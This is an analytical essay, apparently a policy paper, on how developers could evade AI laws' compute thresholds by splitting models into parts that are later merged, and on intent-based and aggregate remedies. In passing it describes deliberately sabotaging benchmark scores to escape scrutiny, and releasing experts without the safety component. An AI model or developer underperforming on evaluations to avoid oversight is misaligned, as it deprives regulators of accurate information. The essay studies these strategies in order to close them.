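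A group of developers could instead start from a smaller model and train the experts for longer. The experts would then diverge more, which tends to make them harder to join. In one of Kumaresan's experiments, the benefit of joining peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 training steps and fell to 14.7% after 20,000. The fall was not large, and keeping some of the model's layers fixed reduced it, so divergence may be a weak obstacle.

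A limit based on breadth is easier to get past, since a mathematics expert and a code expert might each count as narrow.

Models are harder to combine when each has been trained narrowly. The method that takes the least computing is to average the weights of several models, without a router. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that this works badly for models trained intensively on one task, because a gain in one area brings a loss in another, and that models trained on a mixture of tasks combine much more easily. Morrison's group found that averaging could fail completely, with a score of 6.5 for models that had each gone through long specialised training. Routers work much better with specialised models, but Morrison's group still mixed general data into each expert's training. Without that data, the mathematics expert's overall score fell from 36.8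 to 25.8. A rule that allowed only strictly narrow releases might therefore make the parts somewhat harder to combine, if officials could tell a strictly narrow model from one with some general training mixed in.

Whoever joins the parts also chooses which ones to include. Morrison's model had a separate expert for safety. The model scored 94.0 on safety tests with that expert and 74.9 without it, while its scores for mathematics, code and tool use hardly changed. A developer who published the experts separately would rely on other people to add the one that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

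Cloud companies are unlikely to notice when the parts are joined, because this can take very little training. Shi's group needed no further training, and Morrison's group trained only the router, on 5% of the data from one stage. A regulator's best clue is probably a shared starting model. An official could list the published components that descend from the same model, since those are most likely to fit together. But a popular open-weight model can have thousands of descendants, nearly all made by people who have never heard of each other and have no plan to combine anything.

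## What do AI laws already count together?

AI laws with a compute threshold add up one developer's work on one model, including work after the main training run. They mostly don't add up separate models, or the work of developers who have no agreement with each other, even if the results fit together. The main examples are the EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York. The two state laws have no clause against evasion, and the official guidelines on the EU's threshold mention none. So if splitting the work keeps a developer under the threshold, its legal position is the same whether it split the work on purpose or by accident.

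### What the EU adds up

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if the "cumulative" computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computing counts towards the total. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

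A developer should generally count all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes the computing used to train each model it merges and to generate private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts.

Developers may leave out the compute they used to test the model, or to run experiments that only taught their staff something. They may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore publish its synthetic data, train on it, and not count the compute used to generate it, though its competitors could train on the data too.

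The EU's count for a model has no closing date, unlike a bank's count, which ends with the business day. The guidelines treat everything the same developer does after the main training run as work on the same model, even after release. If a developer stops at 9 × 10^24 operations, publishes the model and later adds another 3 × 10^24, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 puts the model over the threshold. The developer must also estimate the total before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission should therefore often hear about a large model before anyone can download it.

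A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original.

A series of companies could each stay under that fraction. Suppose a model took 4 × 10^24 operations, and four unrelated companies improve it in turn, each adding 30% to the total it started from. The final model has taken

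4 × 10^24 × 1.3^4 ≈ 1.14 × 10^25

operations, but none of the four has used more than a third. The Commission could still act, because the fraction is only indicative. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. But it would first have to decide which of the five companies was responsible.

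### What an open developer gains by staying under

The AI Act partly exempts open-source models, which gives their developers an extra reason to stay below 10^25. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and not charge for it. The developer then doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or instructions for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

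A developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. It must then do the paperwork it was exempt from and meet the heavier duties for risky models. Those duties last for the model's whole life, so they are hard to meet for a developer that has published the weights and can't monitor or recall the copies. An open developer could avoid these obligations by publishing four models of 4 × 10^24 operations instead of one of 1.6 × 10^25, as long as nobody counts the four together.

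The exemption also removes records that an official would need to add up the parts. A company that modifies an open model may neither know nor be able to estimate how much computing the original took. In that case, if the original wasn't a systemic risk, the company's limit under the guidelines is a third of 10^23 operations. For an original that took 4 × 10^24 operations, this lowers the limit by a factor of 40, from about 1.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. An original developer who doesn't disclose compute can therefore leave companies that modify the model with more duties.

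Narrow components can fall outside these rules. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It uses this test because it thinks listing the capabilities that make a model general isn't feasible. It makes exceptions for narrow models, so a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations. A developer could release several such models without the 10^25 test applying to any of them, until someone merged them into a general-purpose model.

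### What California and New York add up

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's RAISE Act, has the same counting rule. Governor Hochul signed the act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

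Neither law bans the release of a model. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This stops a rich company from avoiding the label by moving its research into a subsidiary. But the rule combines only the affiliates' revenue, not the computing they use. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. If two companies split the computing, each may stay below it.

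Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the finished model is arguably a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26, so neither seems to be a frontier developer, and nobody has to write the report.

New York's law may partly cover this case, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If the two companies had planned the work together, the state could argue they were a single person that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The state would have to prove an agreement between them, but not that they meant to avoid the law. The definition wouldn't cover a company that downloaded a stranger's model and improved it.

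The original version of New York's law defined large developers by how much they spent on computing, and one requirement was a total of more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version uses revenue instead, which is easier to check but doesn't measure how much AI a company has trained.

Officials in these states have less room than the European Commission to deal with a model that stays just under the threshold. An earlier version of California's bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, lawmakers removed this power and excluded models below the compute threshold to satisfy the bill's opponents. A court might still read the law slightly more broadly, because the law includes an instruction to construe it liberally. Both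 state laws exclude narrow models of any size, because a frontier model must be trained on broad data and designed for general output.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California chose the same threshold, as DLA Piper (2025) noted. Trump later issued an order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

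### Four loopholes

Developers can also get a stronger model out of fewer counted operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this and proposes a remedy for each. It mainly covers Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act, and it predates the Commission's guidelines and both state laws.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model. The executive order didn't make clear whether it counted, so a developer might have trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 6 × 10^25 and reported nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original computing, because it usually takes less than 1% and people have modified Meta's Llama models alone more than 80,000 times.

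They got this figure from the smallest improvement that is clearly real. In a well-known set of training experiments, a model's error varied by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a 2% improvement. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, this requires multiplying the compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up. The later laws are stricter and simpler, because they count all of a developer's own fine-tuning. This seems better. Under the 15% rule, a developer could take a model from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 without crossing the threshold.

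**Model reuse** means using one model to help train another. The most familiar form is distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an older "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reuse could cut the computing needed by up to a factor of ten. That may be too high for distillation. Much of their evidence was that students can be about a tenth of their teacher's size, but students that small aren't necessarily as capable as their teachers. In the experiment they plotted, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

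One suggestion was to either cover every student model whose teacher model was over the threshold or divide the threshold by ten for reused models. New York originally chose the first option. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes how the law covered models made by distilling a frontier model. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed that clause. The EU's guidelines also leave out the computing used to train the teacher, but they count the computing used to generate its outputs if those outputs stay private.

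Pistillo and Villalobos also worried about a developer who trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and sells only the student. California's law partly deals with this, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models. But a student trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs no report of its own.

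**Model expansion** means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. It reaches the same performance with 20% to 76% less computing than training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a lower US threshold for expanded models: 5 × 10^25 operations, or even 2 × 10^25. None of the three laws adopted this, but all three count both stages of training if one developer does both.

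**Extra computation at use** means letting a finished model work longer on each request, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed adding the equivalent training compute to the model's training total.

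They acknowledged that this loophole may be too expensive to use widely, because the developer pays for the extra computing on every request. With open weights, though, the user pays for it and decides how long the model works, so a developer can't know at release what total to report.

| What a developer might leave out | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Its own later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
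| Computing that trained a distillation teacher | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Both stages of an expansion by one developer | Count | Count |
| Computing saved by expansion | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Extra computation at use | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The later laws closed the loopholes that an official can close by adding up operations. Closing most of the others would require estimating how many operations a technique had saved, and those estimates are rough and change whenever somebody improves the technique. New York's distillation clause avoided this difficulty because it depended only on which model was the teacher, but it would have required the state to find out where the student model's training data came from.

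### Four models of 4 × 10^24 operations

Suppose a company trains four related language models with 4 × 10^24 operations each. It publishes their weights one at a time and later merges them into one model. The four totals add up to 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

Each model is well below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If each had its own main training run, they are four separate models, and the company can claim the open-source exemption for all of them. Once the company merges them, it must count all 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the merged model is presumed to pose a systemic risk and loses the exemption. If the company planned the merger from the start, it should notify the Commission as soon as it can foresee the total. If it decides to merge them only after publishing the third model, most of the parts are already public when the Commission learns about the merger.

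The true total may be lower, because models that merge well usually share a starting model. Let S be the operations spent on the shared model and E the extra operations spent on each of the four. Each model's own total is S + E = 4 × 10^24, but the chips trained the shared part only once, so the merged model took

S + 4E = 4 × 10^24 + 3E.

This exceeds 10^25 only if E is more than 2 × 10^24, which means more than half of each model's training came after the split. In the joining experiments described earlier, most of the training went into the shared model, so a realistic set of four might stay below the EU's threshold even after merging. The guidelines don't mention shared starting models, so a cautious official could perhaps insist on counting the full 1.6 × 10^25.

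The Commission could also add up S + 4E if the same company develops all four from one main training run, even if nobody merges them. The guidelines arguably make them a single model from the beginning, since later work by the same developer doesn't create a new one. On that reading, this is the closest any of the three laws comes to covering components that one developer releases separately. However, the guidelines seem to be written for successive versions of a model, and they don't address a model that branches.

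The answer is much less clear if a stranger merges the four models. Merging can take almost no new computing, so if only new computing counts towards the one-third test, the stranger hasn't modified anything significantly and has no duties. If the other three models count as part of the modification, and the four share little or no training, the modification used about three times the original's compute. A small firm would then have the duties of a frontier laboratory because it had merged existing models. Neither result is very satisfying. Someone who merges the models at home and keeps the result has no duties on either reading, because the act's duties fall on those who supply a model commercially, even for free.

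If four companies made the models, the EU treats the companies as one developer only if they work together. When a consortium has a model developed for it and releases it, the consortium's coordinator is usually responsible. Four companies that independently publish compatible models have no coordinator, and the Commission has no reason to add up their totals before somebody merges the models.

In California and New York, the merged model's training compute is only 16% of the threshold of 10^26 operations, whoever made the model. A company would have to merge 26 such models, with no shared training, to cross the threshold.

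The state laws would matter if each model had taken ten times as much computing, since four models of 4 × 10^25 operations add up to 1.6 × 10^26. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the state laws don't mention merging. They refer to "the original training run" and to later changes, but a merged model has four original runs. A court could call merging a material modification and count the computing used to train all four models, or it could count only the small amount used for the merger itself. If four unrelated companies had each trained one of the models, none of them would have used enough computing to be a frontier developer.

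### Powerful models below the limit

A developer may not need to split anything to stay under 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the count of operations includes reinforcement learning, and calls the finding bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

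Anthropic would still be a frontier developer in California if even one of its models crossed the threshold, but the law would not require a report on each of the smaller models, however capable. The EU's threshold is more likely to cover those models because it is 10^25 operations, while California's is 10^26.

All three laws count the computing used for reinforcement learning, but none counts the extra computing that a reasoning model uses to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* observes that the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning roughly coincided with faster progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming around April 2024. The timing doesn't prove that either development caused the change.

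A fixed threshold also allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026. Each of the four models in the example could match that model without any merging.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Loss depends on the model, not on how many jobs trained it, so splitting the work wouldn't change it, and it would reflect gains from a more efficient training method. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

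Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is meant only as a first filter. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

This is a good defence of the EU's rule, because the Commission can correct the filter's mistakes. A developer whose model is over 10^25 operations can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that threshold. It can also change the threshold. The defence works less well for California and New York, where compute decides whether a model is covered at all, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations gets no further scrutiny, no matter what it can do.

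California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour a definition based on compute over one based on what the finished model can do.

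## Could a test of intent work for AI releases?

A test of intent could catch a company that splits a model to escape a legal duty and leaves a record of its reasons. It would miss people who make the same parts for other reasons. A clause modelled on the structuring offence might read:

> *This is an illustration, not the text of any law or bill.* No developer shall, for the purpose of avoiding a duty under this act, divide or attempt to divide the training or release of a model into parts that each fall below the threshold for that duty. No person shall knowingly help a developer to do so.

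The purpose requirement and the bans on attempting and helping follow the U.S. Code. The clause would add little when one developer trains one model in stages, because laws in the EU, California and New York already count the stages together. It would matter more for separate components and companies, which those laws mostly don't count together.

### Published proposals

A clause aimed squarely at split models is hard to find, but two published bills contain related rules that depend on purpose.

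California's SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, included a test of intent, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required courts to ignore the formal separation between affiliated companies if two conditions were met. The companies had to have taken "steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when they set up their corporate structure, and the structure had to frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages. For example, if a rich company had trained a model in a subsidiary with no money in order to avoid liability, the state could have collected from the whole group. Companies could still have had subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, because the test covered only unreasonable steps.

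The other is a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in April 2024. According to *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, the bill made it a misdemeanour to intentionally sabotage a model's benchmark score to reduce regulatory scrutiny. The offence has to depend on purpose, because low scores usually aren't the result of sabotage. thezvi thought it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application.

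### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The clause covers developers, so it needs to define the term. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June draft of the vetoed bill, defined a developer as a person who creates, owns or otherwise has responsibility for a model. It excluded end users and companies that build applications on other people's models. Like New York's law, it treated a group "acting in concert" as one person. Under those definitions, five companies that agreed to train one component each would be a single developer.

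Dividing is harder to define. Someone who splits a deposit has all the cash first, but a developer who releases three components may never have had a single model to split. The end result test from tax law seems the best fit here. It would treat the parts as one if the developer planned from the start for them to work together. A company that plans to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cuts the run to 9 × 10^25 has made a smaller model rather than divided a larger one.

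The techniques Pistillo and Villalobos studied, such as distillation, don't involve division either, and the remedies they propose change how officials count compute, regardless of the developer's purpose. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a compute threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fit under it without making them less dangerous. A broader clause could forbid any step a developer takes to avoid the threshold, but it would punish a company for using an efficient training method to avoid a report while allowing a competitor to use the same method to save money.

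The developer must also know that the duty exists and that the whole would trigger it. As with structuring since Congress reversed *Ratzlaf*, the developer wouldn't have to know that splitting is an offence. Knowledge should be fairly easy to prove for a compute threshold, because developers plan their compute before they start training. For a limit based on breadth, a developer may not know what its components can do together until somebody combines them.

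The remaining question is why the developer divided the model, and developers usually have several reasons. A court could ask whether the developer would have divided it the same way if the reporting duty hadn't existed. Suppose that in March a company plans to train one model using 1.8 × 10^26 operations. In April its lawyers explain the duty. In May, with no new engineering reason, the company changes the plan to three components of 6 × 10^25 operations each, which users will join after release. That sequence would be good evidence that the company meant to avoid the duty. If it had always planned three components, the lawyers' advice would show only that it knew the law.

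### Four cases

Suppose the company's internal messages say to keep each part under 10^26 so that it won't have to file a report. Under a test of intent, the company is guilty, and it may be guilty of an attempt before it publishes anything. The messages are incriminating because of the plan behind them. In a company with three unrelated products, the same words could be ordinary advice about how large to make each model.

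Next, suppose a laboratory releases a language module, a code module and a planning module separately so that it can update one without retraining the others. Under a test of intent, it isn't guilty, even if it knows that each module is below the threshold and is glad of it. Practical reasons like this are common. Shi's group, for example, trained its expert modules separately to keep data private.

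If two unconnected developers publish models that happen to fit together, neither is guilty, because neither divided anything and they had no agreement. This is true even if the second developer studied the first one's model, built the missing half and deliberately stayed under the threshold. The second developer then had the required purpose, but it still didn't divide anything, because it never had the whole.

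Finally, a user might download the parts and join them. The clause wouldn't apply, because the user joined the parts rather than dividing them. It would apply if the user had secretly agreed with the developer to join them, much as a friend who knowingly deposits someone else's cash is guilty of structuring. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered what an innocent user built either. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it would have regulated combinations of a model with other software only if the model was already above the threshold.

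The public could end up with the same capable system in all four cases, but the clause punishes only the first. It would deter evasion but do little about combinations nobody planned.

### Messages, budgets and staff

A cash depositor can leave a long record of transactions, like the limousine owner's 15 or so visits to the bank. An AI developer may release only a few large models a year, so the models' sizes alone are weak evidence of intent.

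As a rough illustration, suppose that training totals are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The chance that a given model falls between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 is then

log10(10/9) / 2 ≈ 0.023,

or about 1 in 44. If three models were independent, they would all fall there about once in 83,000 times, which looks very suspicious. But one company's models tend to share the same chips, budget and starting model. If the first is that size, the next two may well be too, and the evidence is then closer to 1 in 44. A regulator watching fifty developers should expect to see that by chance.

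Documents are much better evidence of intent, because a large project needs budgets, job schedules and instructions for how the parts exchange information. A developer that tested the parts as one system before publishing them separately would struggle to claim it didn't know they worked together.

Cloud companies' records mostly show that someone split a job, not why. Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as something done "for the purpose of avoiding regulation", but they detect it by examining only the jobs. The records could still suggest a purpose if the arrangement is unusual enough. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a well-chosen threshold would force an evader to use more than ten cloud companies. Few businesses would use that many without a good reason.

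Concealment is another clue to intent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers could delay the updates further to obscure the synchronisation pattern. A delay with no technical benefit would be a bit like a false name on a cashier's cheque. According to the paper, it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try compute structuring in practice.

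Staff may be the best source of evidence about intent, because training a large model takes a team, whereas one man can split $27,000 alone. Any member of the team could explain what an ambiguous message meant. The evidence would probably get worse after the first prosecution, because companies would write less down and ask their lawyers more. American courts generally keep legal advice confidential, though not when the client uses it to commit a crime or fraud.

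### Would current duties supply the proof?

A test of intent could only partly work for AI releases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared rules for frontier AI and found that most protect whistleblowers, but that New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul do not.

Even where whistleblower protection exists, it may not cover employees of the company doing the splitting. SB 1047 would have protected an employee who reported an unreasonably dangerous model, even one below the threshold, but only developers with at least one model above the threshold, and their contractors, would have had to respect that protection. California's current law has a similar gap because its duties apply only to frontier developers, which excludes a company that keeps every model under 10^26 operations. An engineer who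 wants to report a split could therefore lose this protection if the split has kept all the company's models under the threshold.

Making splitting illegal would help protect engineers who report it. California's Labor Code already protects employees generally when they report a breach of the law, and SB 1047 left that protection in place. But an engineer who reports a lawful split today isn't reporting a breach.

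The vetoed bill also had a useful rule requiring developers to keep employees' internal complaints, and the company's responses, for at least seven years. Every quarter, developers would have had to share these records with officers and directors whom the complaints didn't implicate. If an engineer had complained that a split was meant to avoid a report, those directors could hardly have denied knowing about the complaint.

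The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have started much lower, at 10^24 operations. According to thezvi, developers would have had to register each training plan in advance, including the maximum compute they would use, where they would train the model and what it was for. The stated purpose would be valuable for an intent test, though thezvi found it odd to ask for it, because a developer who registered three unrelated models and then advertised them as one system would have to explain the inconsistency. But the bill initially sorted models by the compute in their "final training run", so a developer might have avoided registration by training in several runs. A later version, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits.

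Congress is considering audits as well. A bill introduced in July would set national standards for frontier developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks have to cover only frontier models, so an auditor could do the job properly without looking at components below the threshold.

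DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another federal proposal, a discussion draft that includes whistleblower protections but could override state laws on frontier developers. Neither proposal seems close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

An intent test would therefore need a separate requirement to keep records, and that requirement would have to start well below the threshold the test protects. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions a related suggestion that governments monitor compute use below a threshold to learn how people get around it.

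### Objections

Engineers routinely build things in modules, so the existence of three separate components tells a prosecutor almost nothing about intent. The clause should therefore require evidence of purpose beyond the components themselves. This would lead to few convictions, but a company with hundreds of employees would find it hard to evade the limit deliberately without leaving such evidence, and its lawyers would know that.

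The clause could also spare honest developers some regulation. thezvi argues that rules must be much more restrictive for everyone if they have to work against laboratories determined to get around them and officials may not ask whether a laboratory is acting in bad faith. Banking law shows the advantage of asking, since its intent test allows the aggregate test to cover only one bank and one day.

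Fear of prosecution might discourage open research. The Center for AI Policy's bill set prison terms of 10 to 25 years for felonies. thezvi guessed that nobody would fear prison without deserving it, because the government would have to prove that the defendant knowingly broke the rules. The seizures from lawful depositors make this less reassuring, because they didn't require a conviction. A researcher might reasonably fear a long investigation as much as a conviction.

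Civil penalties would reduce that fear, and so would requiring officials to hear the developer before they freeze or seize anything. SB 1047 capped the penalty for its most serious violations at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At the European study's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the three components in the example cost $126 million to train, so the penalty for a first violation could be up to $12.6 million, which is large enough for a company to notice.

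Another useful idea in the June draft was to let a developer who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith avoid liability by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until it complied. A developer who had released the model openly could report the error but couldn't stop strangers from running their copies.

A compute threshold at least exempts most academics, but a limit based on breadth would not. Two students who each published a small, narrow model could be asked whether they had planned to combine the models.

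A penalty after release can't recall the weights, but the clause also covers training and attempts, so officials could sometimes act on the plan before all the parts are released. If a whistleblower came forward after the first of three releases, a court could order the developer to hold back the other two. As with Quist's jigsaw, this would work only if nobody else could supply the missing parts, and the joining experiments suggest that others could supply many of them.

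Foreign and anonymous developers are the hardest to reach. A foreign company with customers or assets in the country could lose them, and the ban on helping would apply to a local cloud company that knowingly arranged the split. Some of the business might move to places with weaker rules, since developers can rent computers remotely and data centres can be built elsewhere. When a developer is anonymous, investigators have no staff to question and no messages to read. Even if they eventually identified the person, three files on a website wouldn't show why the developer had split the release.

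## Could a test of the combined whole work for AI releases?

An aggregate test would apply a limit to the combined components, regardless of who released them or why, so it could cover accidental combinations that a test of intent would miss. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. An official could add up the components' compute, check that a crucial component is missing, test what the components do when combined, or assess the company instead of its models.

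### Adding up the compute

The simplest version of the test adds up the training compute of related releases and applies the threshold to the sum. If a company splits a planned model of 1.8 × 10^26 operations into three components of 6 × 10^25, the sum is still 1.8 × 10^26, and nobody has to read the company's messages to determine why it split the model.

The total compute of a set of models grows with each model added, even if the set's abilities don't. Suppose one company publishes four models of 4 × 10^24 operations each, all of which write code. Another publishes four of the same size, but one writes code, one reads chemistry papers, one makes plans and one operates a computer. Both sets total 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Someone who has one of the coding models gains little from the other three, while someone with the whole second set may have most of a general system. Quist insisted on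 counting only "different" secrets to avoid this mistake, so that 100 codes to one computer wouldn't count as 100. To follow him, an official would have to count only the models that add something new, and couldn't tell which ones those are from the number of operations.

Ordinary updates would also cause false alarms. A laboratory that replaces its small model every two months, using 2 × 10^24 operations each time, would reach a total of 1.2 × 10^25 in a year, even if every version did the same job as the last.

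The official also has to decide which releases are related. It is fairly easy to check whether models share an ancestor, and joining their weights usually depends on this. But users can also connect models by passing text between them, which requires no common ancestor and no training. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a "mixture of agents" in which researchers connected six openly available language models. Language models tend to do better when they can see another model's answer, even a weaker model's. Together the six beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on an automated test that approximates which chatbot answers people prefer. That test is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but as Harned points out, it is unclear how a compute threshold would treat the combination. If the official added up all models that can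 exchange text, the total would include nearly every language model in the world.

Another question is whether to count compute that somebody else paid for. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving open resources out of a developer's total, so a student who adapts a public model doesn't have to count the compute used to train it. But suppose a company publishes a starting model that took 8 × 10^24 operations, then four specialist models built from it that each took another 10^24. Together the five models took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but only 4 × 10^24 would count if the starting model were treated as an open resource. An exclusion like this shouldn't cover a developer's own releases. The paper warns that other narrow ways of counting, such as leaving out discarded branches of development, would let developers game the system.

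*Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens to a model after training. A sum across releases seems suited to the same limited role. Officials could use it to decide which families of models to examine, but it would be a bad reason to ban one.

### Holding back a key part

Under a keystone rule for AI, a developer would have to choose, before its first release, at least one component that the others need to make a general system, and keep that component closed. The public would still get most of the parts. The developer would make this choice early enough to affect what gets released, whereas a running total of releases may not cross the limit until the last part is already out.

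A developer that releases only some parts of a system should keep the part that would be most expensive for others to replace. Suppose a system consists of a language module, a code module, a planning module and a router that directs work between them. The router would be a poor choice to keep, even though the modules don't work together without it, because routers are cheap to train and someone else could make another.

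This resembles the "substantial effort" exception that Quist rejected, but his objection doesn't apply here because training a good planning model takes expertise as well as labour.

Withholding one part may not be enough. As with the missile silos, the developer has to withhold enough parts that the rest can't be combined into a general system. If any four of six components make a general system, it must withhold three. If a public model can already replace one of the missing parts, it must withhold four.

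The rule works only while one developer controls all the parts and nobody else can make the missing one. Suppose company A publishes its language and code modules but not its planning module, and company B publishes its language and planning modules but not its code module. Both have obeyed the rule, but a user can get all three modules by taking the code module from A and the planning module from B. Quist's rule had a better chance of working because one government held the whole photograph, and nobody else was likely to produce the missing piece by accident.

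The developer also has to protect the withheld part from thieves. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out security measures for the largest models, but exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. This exemption is sensible for a model considered alone, since a thief could just download the better one. But a keystone might be weaker than some public model on nearly every test and still be the only part that completes the combination.

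### Testing the parts together

Evaluators could instead combine the components and test what they can do together. This is worth trying because *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Every new release creates new combinations, so developers would have to keep reassessing models they had already published.

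The number of combinations grows very quickly. Each of n components can be in a set or out of it, which gives 2^n sets. One of those is empty and n of them contain a single component, so the number of combinations of two or more is

2^n − n − 1.

Ten components give 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty give 1,048,555. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At that pace, testing the 1,013 combinations one after another would take a team about 81 years.

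Evaluators don't have to test each combination separately. Someone who has ten components can ignore the ones that don't help, so a larger collection should never be less useful than a smaller one. Evaluators can therefore give a skilled team all ten and ask it to build a system that completes some dangerous task. If the team fails, it should also fail with any smaller set, so one test covers all 1,013 combinations. If it succeeds, the evaluators can take out one component at a time and put it back only if the system stops working. After ten of these further tests, every component that remains is necessary.

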